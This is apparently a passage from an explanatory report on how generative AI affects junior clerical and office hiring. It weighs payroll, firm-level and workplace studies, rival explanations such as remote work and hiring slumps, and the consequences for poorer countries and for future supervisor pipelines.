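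These estimates cover all exposed jobs, including programming. The result most relevant to clerks is for jobs that people cannot do from home, where the more exposed occupations include bank tellers, office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists. Young people's employment also grew more slowly in the more exposed of these jobs. In occupations with few graduates, which include most clerical work, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extended to workers aged up to 30. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect people without degrees less than it protects graduates.

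If AI replaces what people learn in college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger, unadjusted estimate is better. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. The data do not settle which explanation is right. Occupations that rely on codified knowledge did lose more young workers, as the first explanation predicts, but that pattern also disappears after adjusting for education.

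The gap between the most and least exposed young workers between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large national government survey, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and disagree most on education, health and public administration. So the finding is fairly secure for private offices but shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

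### Fewer junior hires at firms that adopt AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms instead of occupations. They searched almost 200 million job adverts for jobs that involved building generative AI into a company's work, and counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one. By this measure, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms were adopters. They then used LinkedIn profiles to follow each firm's staff from 2015 to early 2025. Junior employment followed the same path at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment did not show a similar fall.

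Firms that adopted generative AI hired about four fewer juniors per quarter. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe this as a drop of roughly 80%, but they compare it with an average of about five junior hires across all firms. Adopters are much larger and hired about 30 people per quarter, around half of them junior, so their junior hiring probably fell by closer to 25%.

The comparison also counts everyone from associates to executives as "senior", so a gap between junior and senior staff could partly be a gap between clerks and managers. The job adverts are cleaner evidence because Hosseini and Lichtinger could compare adverts for the same occupation at the same firm. After 2022, tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' adverts for juniors but not in their adverts for seniors, though the effect for juniors is only marginally significant. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors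 were taking over senior tasks, the only one of the model's three effects that would create junior work.

The decline began in the first months of 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger think employers stopped hiring for work they expected to automate later. If so, some of the lost posts could return if the software works less well than they expected. The early start is also consistent with a cause other than AI.

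### A hiring slump that hits the young

Remote work is one rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring, since new staff are harder to train at a distance. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakens after allowing for remote work. It also cites research on people aged 20 to 29 in which the link could not be distinguished from zero after allowing for remote work and the economic downturn. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's analysis on payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and adverts instead of payrolls.

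*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses the objection that a general hiring slowdown could also produce the age pattern. For example, people might start a warehouse job at 18 and an accounting job at 22, after a degree. Each job has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 every year. In the warehouse, 25 younger staff turn 22 and replace them, but the accounting firms have to hire 25 graduates. If all employers halve their hiring for two years, the accounting group shrinks to 75, while the warehouse group stays at 100. Because accounting is the more exposed job, the decline would look like an effect of AI.

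This cannot be the whole explanation, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree. They also found one among workers aged 18 to 21, although that sample is small and its figures fluctuate.

Their longer series, which starts in 2018, helps separate the later decline from the pandemic hiring boom. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, but the other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. It was still falling in 2026, long after interest rates had peaked.

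Results from other rich countries are mixed. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study in which employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations fell by about 5.5% relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. They also cite Danish research that found no effect of AI adoption on earnings or hours. The Swedish decline may reflect rules that require employers to lay off the newest staff first, so that cuts fall on beginners whichever tasks the technology affects. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers this explanation. It fits the American payroll data less well, because the decline there came from reduced hiring.

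AI has probably reduced junior hiring in exposed American office jobs, but the 19% gap is better read as an upper estimate of that effect.

### Beginners who gain most from AI

The evidence that favours beginners comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), a workplace study of 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat from small American businesses. About 89% of the agents worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. In late 2020 and early 2021, their employer gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. It suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents got access at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who did not yet.

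Agents who used the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved about 30% more. The most experienced and skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The developers had given extra weight to the best agents' chats when they trained the model, so the assistant probably passed on some of those agents' tacit knowledge.

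Both sets of findings can be true. The support agents kept the same job, so the study measures how much each one improved, but not how many agents the firm needed later. If beginners resolve 30% more problems, 77 of them can do the work of 100. But an employer may prefer to hire beginners if a few months' experience no longer makes much difference.

The effect on junior workers also depends on how recent the tool is. A company that would have used an AI assistant to train its newest staff in 2021 might now have an AI agent handle the easy chats that those staff learned on.

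### When automation closes the door to a job

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) proposes that automation's effect on a job depends on which tasks it takes over. If a machine takes over the inexpert tasks, which almost anybody could do, fewer people qualify for the remaining work and those who do earn more. If it takes over the expert tasks, which need training, more people can do the job and pay falls.

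Two American clerical occupations illustrate this. Both lost routine tasks to computers, but accounting clerks mostly lost easy tasks and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost the difficult record-checking and kept the counting and stocking. The table gives Autor and Thompson's estimates, with hourly pay adjusted for inflation.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Pay, 1980 | Pay, 2018 |
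|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers, accounting and auditing clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

They found the same pattern across 303 occupations. To measure expertise without judging each task themselves, they treated a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialised words. They accept that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because better software met all the demand for bookkeeping.

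The theory assumes that whoever holds the job does all its remaining tasks, but the trainee invoice clerk may not be able to. If AI codes the deliveries and works out the bills, she is left with disputes and missing pallets, which she has not yet learned to handle. If AI instead tells her how to settle a dispute, as the support assistant told agents how to reply, she can do the job sooner and the veteran's experience is worth less.

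American payroll data look more like the case in which AI removes the easy tasks, except that pay has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, although their data leave out bonuses. Wages may adjust slowly, or AI may be removing easy and hard tasks at once.

### What is known about poorer countries

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* applies Autor and Thompson's idea to entry requirements, but direct evidence on rank in developing countries is thin. The payroll and résumé studies cover only the United States, and the foreign results that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite come from Sweden and Denmark. The Chinese estimates separate entry-level jobs from others, but the World Bank's estimates for South Asia do not. Researchers could fill that gap by sorting the South Asian adverts by years of experience required.

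The American result may not apply to most firms in poorer countries. The adopting firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study have about 550 employees on average, and ADP's sample contains few firms with fewer than ten. Most workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses with fewer than ten employees, and a shop with one clerk has no junior and senior clerks to compare. Beginners in offices that still use paper may also spend more of their day filing and carrying documents, which would make them less exposed than American trainees.

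A similar pattern is most likely in large outsourcing firms, partly because their staff leave so often. Industry estimates put turnover in contact centres at about 60% a year, so a centre that replaced only four-fifths of its leavers would shrink by 12% in a year, and nearly all of the reduction would be among new workers. Managers' reports and job adverts in the Philippines also suggest this pattern, though neither shows how many junior jobs have been lost.

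### Where supervisors come from

Employers use junior posts to assess workers, teach them how the firm works and build up a pool of candidates for promotion. Suppose a bank hires 100 trainee clerks a year, 30 of whom are still there after five years, and needs ten new supervisors a year. If it cuts hiring by 19%, it will have 24 candidates instead of 30. If it cuts hiring by 60%, it will have only 12 and must promote almost all of them. It would notice the shortage only five years after the cut.

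Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior workers' chance of promotion at firms that adopted AI rose slightly, from about 0.82% to 0.85% a quarter. Because these firms had 9% fewer juniors, the number of junior promotions still fell by about 5%.

Juniors who are hired may also get less training. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe Garicano and Rayo's argument that juniors do routine work in exchange for training. If software does that work, the firm loses its reason to teach them. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Ide warns that a technology that replaces beginners and helps experts can leave fewer experts later, if beginners lose access to the best firms and mentors. A firm that stops training saves money immediately, but the shortage of experts comes years later and may hurt a competitor that would have hired its former trainees.

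A shortage may not follow. Firms may need fewer managers if software lets one do the work of several, and AI may teach people faster. Support agents who had used the assistant stayed more productive during outages, when it gave them no suggestions, so they had learned something from it. But they learned while handling customers' problems all day, and trainees who aren't hired don't get that practice.

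Firms in richer countries can rely for some years on clerks and supervisors they trained before AI arrived. Where office work is still new and AI takes over the first clerical jobs, employers may have no such workers. They would then have to recruit supervisors who had never done the work they oversee, or pay to train supervisors without getting routine work from them in return.
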